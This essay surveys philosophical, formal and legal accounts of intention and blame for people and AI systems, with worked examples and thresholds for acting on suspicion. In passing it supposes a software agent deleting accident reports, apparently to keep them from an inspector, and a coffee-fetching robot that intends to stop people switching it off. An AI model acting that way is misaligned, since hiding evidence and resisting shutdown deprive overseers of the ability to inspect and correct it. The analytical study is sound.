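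Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. Pulling the lever costs the agent 2 units of effort or danger, and N is 10. Doing nothing instead of pulling the lever raises the probability of the sixth death by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The cost factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, so an agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for that death. If N were 100, the degree would be 0.784. The agent's blameworthiness for each of the other five deaths is zero, because pulling the lever could not have prevented them.

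The size of the sacrifice matters because we do not usually blame people for refusing to make enormous ones. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, few people would blame him for doing nothing, even though Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes replace the agent's own probabilities with the ones he should have had. They would do this for a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, which allows the formula to cover negligence. All the probabilities date from before the act, so the degree is the same whether or not the sixth person survives. This matches the view of philosophers who deny that luck in results affects how much blame someone deserves.

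The formula also ignores intention. A bystander who turns a trolley away from five people and towards one gets the maximum degree for the one death, if the alternative had no extra cost, even though she was trying to save lives. Someone who intends a death can get zero. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, certain that a third man, Black, would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. By Jones's estimate, the poisoning does not make Smith's death any more likely, so his degree is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, partly because nobody could be that certain in a realistic case.

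Groups cause a similar difficulty. If each fisherman in a fleet reasonably expects the others to overfish, his own catch makes little difference to whether the stocks collapse, and his degree of blameworthiness may be very low. The fleet, treated as one agent, has a degree close to 1 because it could have agreed to fish less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question of how to divide that blame among the fishermen to further research.

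### What the agent was trying to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately because the formula does not include it. They do so in four steps, assuming that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

1. Choose an alternative to what the agent did, and one or more variables that the act affected.
2. Imagine that the agent takes the alternative, but that those variables still have the values the original act would have given them.
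3. If the alternative is now at least as good for the agent, and no smaller set of variables would make it so, the agent intended to affect those variables.
4. Of the values that the agent thought these variables might take, the agent intended the best one.

The third step allows for sets of variables because people often have more than one reason for acting. Louis plants a bomb under a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Fixing either death alone does not remove his reason, but fixing both does, so he intended to affect both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death would be enough to remove his reason, and Sibella's death would count as a side effect.

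The last step deals with risky acts. A doctor removes part of a patient's cancerous lung because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. She intended to affect whether he lived, and the best result she thought possible was a cure, so she intended to cure him.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternative the test compares the action with. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or not worked at all. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

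Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. In the looped version of the trolley problem, if the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the person on the side track and another for his death, the bystander intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable when she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him, which resembles Gilbert Harman's reply about the bomber who needs his victims only to seem dead. The modeller therefore still has to settle the problem of closeness before calculating.

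### Would another act do just as well?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) kept the idea of guaranteeing a result but applied it to particular outcomes. Under its definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another act would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him, the garage 30, and Alice's car nothing.

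| What we guarantee | Value to Bob of burning | Value to Bob of not burning | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 0 | |
| That the car is destroyed | 70 | 0 | No |
| That he gets the money | 70 | 100 | Yes |

Bob would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway.

The definition also has to cover actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and has a 10% chance of surviving with it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, operating is worth 0.1. If the patient dies, the test is whether not operating would be at least as good if he were guaranteed to die in the circumstances where the operation fails. Not operating would still be worth 0, which is less than 0.1, so the robot did not intend the death. Now suppose the patient lives. If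 he were certain to survive without surgery in exactly the circumstances where surgery would have saved him, not operating would be worth 0.1, the same as operating, so the robot intended him to survive.

The general condition is that

expected utility of what the agent did ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the chosen outcomes guaranteed

As in the earlier definition, no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the condition. Otherwise, an irrelevant side effect could count as intended just because someone added it to the set.

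Ward and colleagues object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that an agent intends the best outcome it thought possible. They imagine an algorithm that recommends programmes and receives a reward when the user keeps watching. The reward is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, although the algorithm can't make this happen. By the earlier rule, the algorithm intends the viewing that occurs while the user is asleep, but not the ordinary viewing that it chose the programmes to produce. Under the newer definition, it intends the ordinary viewing but not the viewing during sleep, because the sleeping user would have kept the app on whatever the algorithm recommended, so guaranteeing that outcome changes nothing.

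A general proof shows that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own causal model. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause what it believes it can't affect. The reference to the agent's own model also explains a standard case. Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he does not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

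A second result uses diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to something it values. In Bob's diagram, an arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but none runs from the car to anything he cares about. Such a diagram can rule out an intention but can't establish one, because a path guarantees only that the outcome is intended for some values of the probabilities and utilities.

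The definition treats an agent's means as intended. A robot fetching coffee may have to get the beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off. If something guaranteed that nobody would switch it off, the robot could skip that last step, so under the definition it intends to stay on.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention excludes foreseen side effects, even certain ones. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, it identifies purpose but not knowledge. Bob knew that he would destroy Alice's car, but doing so was not his purpose. The law is often stricter. Hal Ashton, who drew up requirements for a legal definition of intent in algorithms, wanted it to include indirect intent, as when someone blows up a plane for the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die.

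### Changing the world to see what the agent does

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent acts differently. If the agent does, and no smaller set of guarantees would have the same effect, the agent intended that outcome.

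The two versions provably agree if the agent meets two conditions. The first is that it always makes the best possible choice, whatever intervention the observer makes. The second is that it departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. Without the second condition, if Bob is sure to get the money and loses nothing by burning the garage, he may burn it anyway out of indifference, and the observer will see no change. The theorem does not rule out that the two versions also agree for some other agents.

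Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version applies very widely, because many systems adjust to changes around them. A thermostat turns off the heating if something else warms the room, so it seems to intend the room to be warm. They say the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent. But someone who doubts whether a program has intentions will also doubt whether describing it as a rational agent is more than a convenience.

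Ward and colleagues applied their test of intention to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, this agent ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not enough by itself to explain its behaviour. Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes that included the coin, so it may still have played a smaller role. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was placed in front of it, so under the test it counts as intending to get the coin.

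They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. By the behavioural test, it had therefore intended him to get medical help. In another trial, the researchers instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned bananas unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

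A third trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making something dangerous, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a simple application of the test implies that it had translated the text *in order to* give him that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the dangerous thing. They add that if GPT-4 understood the instructions all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm, it may have intended to instruct the user.

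Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. In a causal model, an intervention changes one variable and nothing else, but a sentence in a prompt may also change what a language model believes or pursues. Ward and colleagues give an example exchange for each point and report no error rates, so the trials show how to use the method but not how reliable it is.

An investigator could use this test to find out whether the software agent that deleted the warehouse's accident reports meant to keep them from the inspector. He would guarantee that the inspector won't read the reports and see whether the agent still deletes them. He could do this by cancelling the inspection, but a program that simply clears old files before every scheduled visit would then stop deleting them too, even though it wasn't trying to hide them. A better method is to leave the visit on the calendar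 and tell the agent that the inspector has no access to the archive. But that message might alert the agent to the reports' importance, and it might keep them for that reason.

### How close the agent came to the best plan for the harm

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a different method, which investigates a harm after it has happened by assessing how closely the agent behaved like one that was trying to cause it. The model lists the possible states of the world and the probability of moving from one to another after each action. If the harm is a car hitting a pedestrian, for example, a computer can calculate three probabilities of a collision from any state: the lowest that any driving policy could achieve, the highest, and the probability under the car's actual policy. The paper derives two measures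 from these probabilities.

- Scope of agency = highest − lowest
- Intention-quotient = (this car's − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The scope of agency measures how much the car could affect the result. The intention-quotient is 1 if the car drives in the way most likely to cause a collision and 0 if it drives in the way least likely to cause one. A hypothetical example with two moments before a crash shows how to combine the two measures.

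| Distance from the pedestrian | Lowest | Highest | This car | Scope of agency | Intention-quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 5 metres | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average scope is 0.5. To combine the quotients, we weight each moment by its scope, because what the car does matters more when it can still make a difference. The result is (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Cano Córdoba and colleagues required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The car's average scope is exactly the minimum and its quotient is above 0.75, so the test counts its behavior as evidence of intention.

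In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crossing where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome. They therefore generated similar scenarios by varying the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian.

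They compared this car with two others. One had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone. The other still had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the result was inconclusive.

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) explains that the first car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The verdict was therefore correct, but testing one purpose-built car can't show how often the method would find intention where there was none. Cano Córdoba also calls the thresholds arbitrary and says the people involved should ideally agree on them beforehand. A criminal court, for instance, might want a higher standard than a civil one.

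The method does not require a perfect plan, because an agent may intend something and still not pursue it in the best way. According to the thesis, this can happen if the agent's developers stopped training it too early or trained it in surroundings slightly different from those it now faces, or if it is balancing several goals.

But a high quotient does not distinguish an aim from a side effect. Burning the garage makes the destruction of Alice's car certain, and not burning it keeps the car safe. The scope of agency and the quotient are therefore both 1, the strongest possible evidence under this test that Bob was trying to destroy the car, even though he did not care about it. Further scenarios would correct this only if they varied his real reason, the insurance money. If the garage were uninsured, he would not burn it, and the quotient would fall to 0. The investigator must already suspect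 Bob's aim to choose such scenarios.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only evidence of intention, because their method does not examine the agent's beliefs. A car that wrongly believes the crossing is empty might drive just like one that intends to kill a pedestrian.

### Responsibility without intention

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers defines responsibility without reference to intention. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its act caused the outcome and it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Even if the outcome was equally likely either way, the agent is responsible if it believed that the alternative would have been less likely to *cause* it.

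The second part of the definition is for cases like a firing squad. Each of ten marksmen is certain that the others will shoot, so none thinks that his shot makes the prisoner's death more likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula therefore gives each a degree of zero. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. Under his definition, all ten are responsible, because each knew that he could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely.

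For Beckers, the probability of the outcome still takes priority over the probability of causing it. He imagines two assassins, each controlling one switch on a bomb that explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on, and turns on his own to make certain. The first switch stays off, and the bomb explodes because of the second. By his own estimate, the second assassin raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But he lowered the chance that his own choice would cause it from 60% to 40%, because one of the detonators works only when his switch is off. Beckers holds him responsible, whereas an earlier definition by Braham and van Hees would excuse him because it required agents to minimise the chance of causing the harm.

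Beckers's definition of responsibility combines a requirement about outcomes with one about the agent's beliefs, and an agent has to meet both. Bob is responsible for the destruction of Alice's car, since he caused it and knew that he could have prevented it by not starting the fire. The robot surgeon is not responsible for its patient's death, because operating made death less likely. If Ruth is certain that the folder holds only duplicates, she is not responsible for the inspector having nothing to read. If she tries to hide the reports but the backup works, she is not responsible for that outcome either, because it did not happen.

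Beckers treats responsibility for an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for blame. An assassin whose bullet misses is not responsible for the death, though his act may still be blameworthy. Beckers suggests that a later definition of blame might have to include harm and possibly intention. For AI systems, he also assumes that a program controls any action that results from its running correctly.

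### Scoring a system instead of an act

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far an AI system behaves like something with intentions, regardless of what, if anything, it intended on a particular occasion. They call this functional intentionality and say it does not imply consciousness or legal personhood. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

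- Purpose: its behaviour serves a stable objective.
- Foresight: it anticipates later consequences.
- Volition: it starts tasks that nobody asked for.
- Temporal commitment: it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- Coherence: its steps and explanations fit its ends.

The average gives the system a level from 0 to 4, and a higher level calls for closer human supervision. In a hypothetical example, a program with little oversight drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. It scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, so the lawyer might have to approve important clauses. Developers could also lower the score by giving a system less memory or preventing it from starting tasks by itself.

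Chiappetta and Mahari describe this as an unvalidated proposal. They don't know whether different evaluators would give similar scores, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Averaging the scores can also hide differences that matter for blame. A system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, the same as one that scores 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. The first pursues its objective persistently without anticipating the damage, while the second may anticipate it.

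The score could help the warehouse company decide how much freedom to give an agent in the first place, but it would not show why the company's agent deleted the reports. A system at level 4 might delete a folder by mistake, and one at level 1 might do so because somebody had told it to hide the evidence.

### What each test assumes about the agent

The tests give different results for Alice's car partly because they measure different things. Using any of them also requires assuming something about the agent or its surroundings.

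| Test | Result for Alice's car | What the user must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blameworthiness | Degree of 1, if not burning has no extra cost | The right probabilities and costs |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, intention | Not intended | The agent maximises expected utility, and the user knows its beliefs and values |
| Ward and colleagues, first version | Not intended | The user knows the agent's causal model and values |
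| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Not intended, if Bob still burns the garage when the car is doomed anyway | The agent responds to changes in the best way for its goals, and sees the situation as the observer does |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Strong evidence of intention, unless the scenarios vary his reason | The model of the surroundings is correct, and the agent's own picture of them is close to it |
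| Beckers | Responsible | The agent has probabilities for outcomes and for causing them, and controls its act |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | None, since the test scores systems | Behaviour under evaluation resembles behaviour in use |

Developers often write down what they reward a program for during training, but the program may learn to value something else. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin and learned to run to the end of the level. Anyone who used the training reward as its utility function would have concluded that it intended to get the coin, and the mistake became visible only when researchers moved the coin. Inferring values from behaviour instead brings back the problem that many combinations of goals and errors fit whatever an agent does. The behavioural version avoids this problem by assuming that the agent makes no errors, so the further a real program is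 from that ideal, the less the result shows about what the program was trying to do.

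## How to judge when the intention stays unknown

Suppose an investigator has read Ruth's messages, questioned her twice and searched the disk, and still can't tell whether she deleted the folder to hide the reports. The warehouse company still has to decide what to do about her. It can withhold blame until somebody proves what she intended, judge her by the result, that the inspector had nothing to read, or ask whether a reasonable clerk would have done the same.

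### Withholding blame until there is proof

In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) starts from the ordinary presumption that people are responsible for what they do, then asks whether ignorance might excuse far more people than we think. People aren't to blame for failing to learn everything they could have found out. For example, Ed watches for signs while walking in the woods but misses one and strays onto private land. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but nobody expects a walker to do that.

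Rosen thinks ignorance of right and wrong can excuse people in the same way. A lord in ancient Sumer buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody objects to slavery on principle. A father in 1952 saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects takes the difference for granted. Both act wrongly, but each would have needed exceptional moral insight to realise it. If the daughters later reproach their father, he should apologise and make amends, but Rosen thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him.

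His argument then becomes much more general.

1. A person who doesn't know that she is doing wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong for which she is to blame.
3. The same is true of the earlier wrong, so blame must begin with an akratic act. An act is akratic, as *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (2011) defines the term, if the agent does it in the belief that she should act differently.
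4. We rarely have good enough grounds for saying that someone acted akratically.

According to *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009), Rosen concludes in the later, published version that we are almost never warranted in confidently judging someone blameworthy. To blame Ruth for throwing away the memo about the folder, we would have to know that she believed at the time that she ought to read it. After years of pointless memos, she may have thought nobody needed to read it.

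Many philosophers reject the claim that blame must begin with an akratic act. If Ruth doesn't care whether the belt injures anyone, she seems blameworthy even if she sees nothing wrong with her indifference. Robison (2018), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, accepts the claim about akrasia for the sake of argument and still holds that blame is sometimes justified. The fourth step seems too strong for some cases. If Ruth had written to a friend on Friday afternoon that she was about to do something she knew was wrong, we would have good evidence of akrasia, though not certainty.

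In *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, Vilhauer (2015) argues that blame requires a high standard of proof because it can harm people. His argument is about whether people act freely, but it can be extended to what they intend. In his example, neuroscientists implant a device in Skip's brain that may take over his reasoning once, at random, without anyone being able to tell. Skip commits a murder, and other neuroscientists then find and remove the device. Vilhauer thinks that even a 99% chance that the device never operated would not justify making Skip suffer for the murder, though detaining him for observation might be sensible.

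Vilhauer concludes that serious blame, such as brutal imprisonment or lasting public disgrace, is justified only if nobody could reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a similar reason. Praise needs much less evidence. If a similar device may have caused Pip to rescue a man from a shark, we can thank Pip even if there is only a 1% chance that the courage was his own, because thanking him harms nobody. Vilhauer also argues that anyone who thinks it worth debating whether ordinary people act freely must accept that people can reasonably doubt it. By his standard, serious blame would then never be justified, even for someone who had confessed to planning the harm.

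Waiting for proof lets some wrongdoers escape blame, especially careful ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 clerks who delete records before an inspection mean to hide them, and that 15 of those 20 leave no trace of their plan. The company will blame at most 5 of the 20, and others will learn not to put anything in writing. It can still take away Ruth's access to the archive and compensate the worker whose wrist the belt broke, since neither requires proof of what she intended. But if she did mean to hide the reports, the worker never hears anyone acknowledge that she wronged him.

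### Judging by the result

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that praise and blame should ultimately depend on intention. He noticed that people don't follow this principle in practice, and thought this was fortunate. If we resented bad intentions as strongly as bad acts, we would want to punish people for wishes we merely suspected, and "every court of judicature would become a real inquisition". Even people who behaved impeccably would not be safe. He concluded that human courts should punish only acts that cause or attempt harm, and leave secret intentions to God. Vernon Smith (2025), in *Of the final cause of the irregularity of sentiments*, connects the argument with present-day governments such as North Korea's and Russia's.

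Adam Smith saw another advantage in judging by results. People who feel dreadful about harm they caused by accident learn to be careful with other people's happiness.

The inquisition argument doesn't support a purely outcome-based policy. Smith wanted courts to punish attempts, and recognising an attempt requires some idea of what the agent was trying to do. Asking Ruth why she deleted the folder isn't an inquisition either, because the folder is already gone. The argument gives courts a reason to wait for a harmful act or an attempt before they investigate someone's intentions, but no reason to ignore those intentions afterwards.

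Ignoring intentions could lead the police to investigate people more often. Barbara Wootton, a social scientist and magistrate, proposed in 1963 that courts should convict people for what they did and consider their state of mind only when deciding how to prevent a repetition. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the police would then have to investigate every blow, including the obviously accidental ones.

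Consequentialists have a different reason to care less about intention, because they treat blaming someone as an act with its own consequences. Henry Sidgwick held that utilitarians should praise a quality according to how useful the praise is, not how useful the quality is. J. J. C. Smart imagined a man who jumped into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saved a drowning stranger, who turned out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong judged by its consequences, but Smart thought we should praise the rescuer, and perhaps give him a medal, because we want people to save lives.

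So a consequentialist doesn't have to blame people whenever things turn out badly. But if blaming Ruth would make other clerks more careful with records, a consequentialist has a reason to blame her even if she did nothing wrong. Schlick's account of blame ran into the same difficulty. Adam Smith discussed a sentinel executed for falling asleep on watch. He accepted that the penalty might be necessary to protect the army, but said a humane observer would see the sentinel as an unfortunate victim and gladly save him, whereas the same observer would be furious if a murderer escaped.

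Jeremy Bentham gave a utilitarian explanation for why we excuse people who couldn't have acted differently. He thought punishing them was useless because the threat of punishment has no effect on them. Hart pointed out that punishing them might still deter other people, who could no longer hope to escape by inventing an excuse. If it is wrong to punish the blameless even when doing so would deter others, deterrence can't explain why we excuse them.

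### For and against strict liability

Strict liability is the legal version of judging by the result. One argument for it is that victims often can't find out what happened inside a company. Another is that it gives companies a reason to reconsider whole activities as well as individual precautions. Suppose the warehouse company's weekend job saves it $500 a year in storage and costs other people an average of $800 a year. No further precaution would help, and a court would consider it reasonable to run the job. If the company pays only for carelessness, it will keep the job running. If it pays for every loss, the job costs it $300 a year more than it saves, so it will switch the job off. A third argument, from Honoré, is that those who take the gains from an activity should bear its losses.

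The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued against making strict liability the general rule. In *The Criminal Law*, a lecture from his book *The Common Law* (1881), he says that people should bear their own losses unless there is a special reason to shift them, most often that somebody was to blame. He approved of *Brown v. Kendall*, a Massachusetts case in which a man raised a stick to separate two fighting dogs and accidentally hit another man in the eye. The court held that the man with the stick didn't have to pay unless he had failed to take ordinary care.

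The case against strict liability is much stronger when it leads to punishment rather than compensation. Money can at least compensate the victim, whoever pays it. But when a court convicts someone of a serious crime, it publicly condemns him, and if he did nothing wrong the condemnation is false. Hart added that excuses allow people to plan their lives. Someone who tries to obey the law can be fairly confident of staying out of prison, but under strict criminal liability an accident could put her there. It is therefore reasonable to make the warehouse company pay for what its weekend job destroys, but not to imprison Ruth without showing that she was at fault.

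### Comparing the act with what a reasonable person would do

Holmes thought courts should judge most conduct by an objective standard. In his view, the one purpose that all punishment serves is to prevent the conduct the law forbids. The state threatens people to give them a reason to obey, and carries out its threats so that others will keep believing them. Holmes admitted that the state then uses the person it punishes as a means to other people's welfare, but he replied that every society does the same when it conscripts soldiers.

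If the aim is to prevent certain conduct, what people do matters more than how wicked they are. In the next lecture, *Torts*, Holmes finds the common ground of civil liability in conduct that would be blameworthy in a person of ordinary intelligence and prudence. He says that the courts of Heaven will no doubt make allowances for a man born hasty and awkward, but the man's accidents trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless. They can therefore require him to meet their standard or pay. If he says that he thought hard and did what seemed prudent to him, the jury must still decide whether it *was* prudent. In *Fraud, Malice, and Intent*, Holmes argues that even the civil wrongs with those names don't require actual wickedness.

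*Breach of Duty in Negligence* quotes another argument from the legal scholar Richard Wright. If people only had to be as careful as they were able to be, the risks that others are allowed to impose on us would depend on the abilities of whoever we met, so nobody could count on being reasonably safe.

An objective standard can also become more precise over time. Holmes cites a law of King Alfred's about a man impaled on a spear that someone else is carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the butt, but not if the spear was level. A judge could apply this rule without asking what the carrier had been thinking. Similarly, the warehouse company could require clerks to get a second signature before deleting any accident report, and then it would only need to check for the signature.

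Even without such a rule, the company can judge Ruth by the standard. A reasonable clerk would have looked inside a folder called "Accidents, originals" before deleting it and asked somebody about copies. If Ruth did neither, she fell short of the standard whether she was hiding the reports, freeing disk space or making a mistake. The company can hold her responsible for that without deciding which explanation is true, but it can't conclude that she meant to deceive the inspector.

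Hart's objection is that some people can't do what a reasonable person would do. Holmes saw this too. He wrote that such a person may be "morally without stain" and still be liable, and that the law's threats are most dangerous to those who are likely to go wrong through temperament, ignorance or folly. He made exceptions only for clear incapacities, such as blindness, early childhood and severe insanity. Hart thought that, before punishing someone for negligence, a court should ask two questions:

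- Did he fail to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken?
- Could he, with his own mental and physical capacities, have taken them?

In *What Does It Say About Me*, Greenberg describes Hart as basing responsibility for negligence on the agent's capacity to do what the law requires. If Ruth has severe dyslexia and the company never gave her the reading software she asked for, the precaution she failed to take may have been beyond her. Hart's second question also concerns her mind, but her capacities are easier to establish than what she intended on one Friday evening. The company can look at her medical records, her training and how she has handled other folders.

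### How strong a suspicion has to be

Whichever policy it prefers, the company has to decide how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth meant to hide the reports. Acting against her if she didn't has a cost C, and holding back if she did has a cost B. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, because the action is a mistake only if she is innocent. The expected cost of holding back is p × B. Acting is better when

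(1 − p) × C < p × B

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (B + C), so the company should act if

p > C / (C + B)

The threshold depends on which action the company is considering. The table uses invented costs and sets p at 39%, one observer's estimate of the probability of concealment after a second folder disappeared.

| Response | C | B | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of holding back |
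|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for concealment | 9 | 1 | 90% | 5.49 | 0.39 |
| Suspension without pay | 6 | 4 | 60% | 3.66 | 1.56 |
| Payment of damages | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Removing permission to delete files | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.61 | 1.56 |

A 39% suspicion is enough to remove the permission, but not enough for the other three. Suspension is also a restraint, but it needs more evidence because it does more harm to an innocent clerk.

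The thresholds resemble standards that courts already use. In most civil cases, where wrongly making someone pay is about as bad as wrongly letting him off, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests setting C at 10 and B at 1, which gives a threshold of about 91%. Vilhauer's verdict on Skip is much stricter, since if even 99% isn't enough, C must be at least 99 times as large as B.

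The threshold for restraint is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that removing Ruth's permission achieves nothing unless she was hiding the reports. If she deleted them by mistake, she may well make the same mistake again. Restraint should depend on the probability that she will delete something important in future, for any reason, and that could be well above 39%.

### Whether desert is a matter of costs

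Many people would object that blame shouldn't be decided by its expected benefits. If Ruth is innocent, she has a right not to be blamed, and the benefits to everyone else don't entitle the company to override that right.

But even someone who thinks only the guilty deserve blame needs to know how much evidence of guilt to require. If certainty were required, nobody could ever be blamed. Any lower standard means accepting that some innocent people will be blamed. The formula can help choose the standard, while desert still determines what the evidence has to show, which is that Ruth meant to hide the reports.

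The objection is stronger against some choices of numbers. Suppose newspapers are pressing the company to blame somebody, and it therefore sets B at 81. With C still at 9, the threshold falls to 9 / (9 + 81), or 10%, so a weak suspicion is enough to condemn Ruth. The formula allows this. Anyone who takes desert seriously has to leave such pressure out of B and count only what is lost when a guilty person escapes the blame she deserves.

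Passing the 90% threshold may be necessary for blame without being sufficient. L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The probability that any given spectator got in without paying is 50.1%, so on the usual civil standard the organisers could sue each of them and win. If only 50 had paid, the probability would be 95%, which is above the threshold for blame, but it would still seem unfair to blame a particular man when nobody has any evidence about him in particular.

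### Blaming someone a little

If we blamed Ruth in proportion to the evidence, giving her 39% of the blame for a 39% suspicion, we would certainly blame her the wrong amount. She deserves all the blame for concealing the reports if she meant to hide them, and none of it if she didn't. Proportional blame may still seem fairer than choosing between the two, and some courts in early modern Europe did something like it, imposing a lighter punishment when there was strong suspicion but not full proof.

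The formula gives little support to the idea either. If the costs of a mistake rise in step with the amount of blame, each extra bit of blame has an expected cost of 5.49 per unit and an expected benefit of 0.39. If the first bit isn't worthwhile, none of it is. Partial blame does make sense if a mild mistake is much less than proportionally bad. Suppose the harm depends on the *square* of the mistake, and let *x* be the amount of blame, from 0 to 1. The total expected cost is then

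(1 − p) × C × x² + p × B × (1 − x)²

which is lowest when

x = pB / (pB + (1 − p)C)

With the same values of C and B and a 39% suspicion, x is 0.39 / 5.88, or about 7% of full blame. It would be 39% only if C and B were equal, and they aren't if blaming the innocent is worse than sparing the guilty.

Money is easier to divide than blame. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman harmed by a drug to sue several of its makers, although she couldn't show whose product her mother had taken. Each company could be made to pay in proportion to its share of the market, so over many such cases each would pay for roughly the amount of harm it had caused. Errors in blame don't average out this way, because an innocent clerk who is blamed gains nothing when a guilty one elsewhere is blamed too little.

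The company can do better by looking for a lesser fault it can prove. If Ruth admits that she never opened the folder, the company can blame her fully for carelessness without blaming her at all for concealment. It can also tell her its suspicions and ask her to explain herself, which commits it to much less than blaming her a little.

### When there may be no intention to find

Ruth certainly has intentions, but the warehouse company may have none. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the company has intentions of its own, and a 95% chance that, if it does, it meant to hide the reports. The probability that it meant to hide them is then 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. More evidence about the deletion could raise that to 30% at most, well short of the 90% threshold for blame. A regulator could still impose restraints on the company, because 28.5% is above the 20% threshold for restraints.

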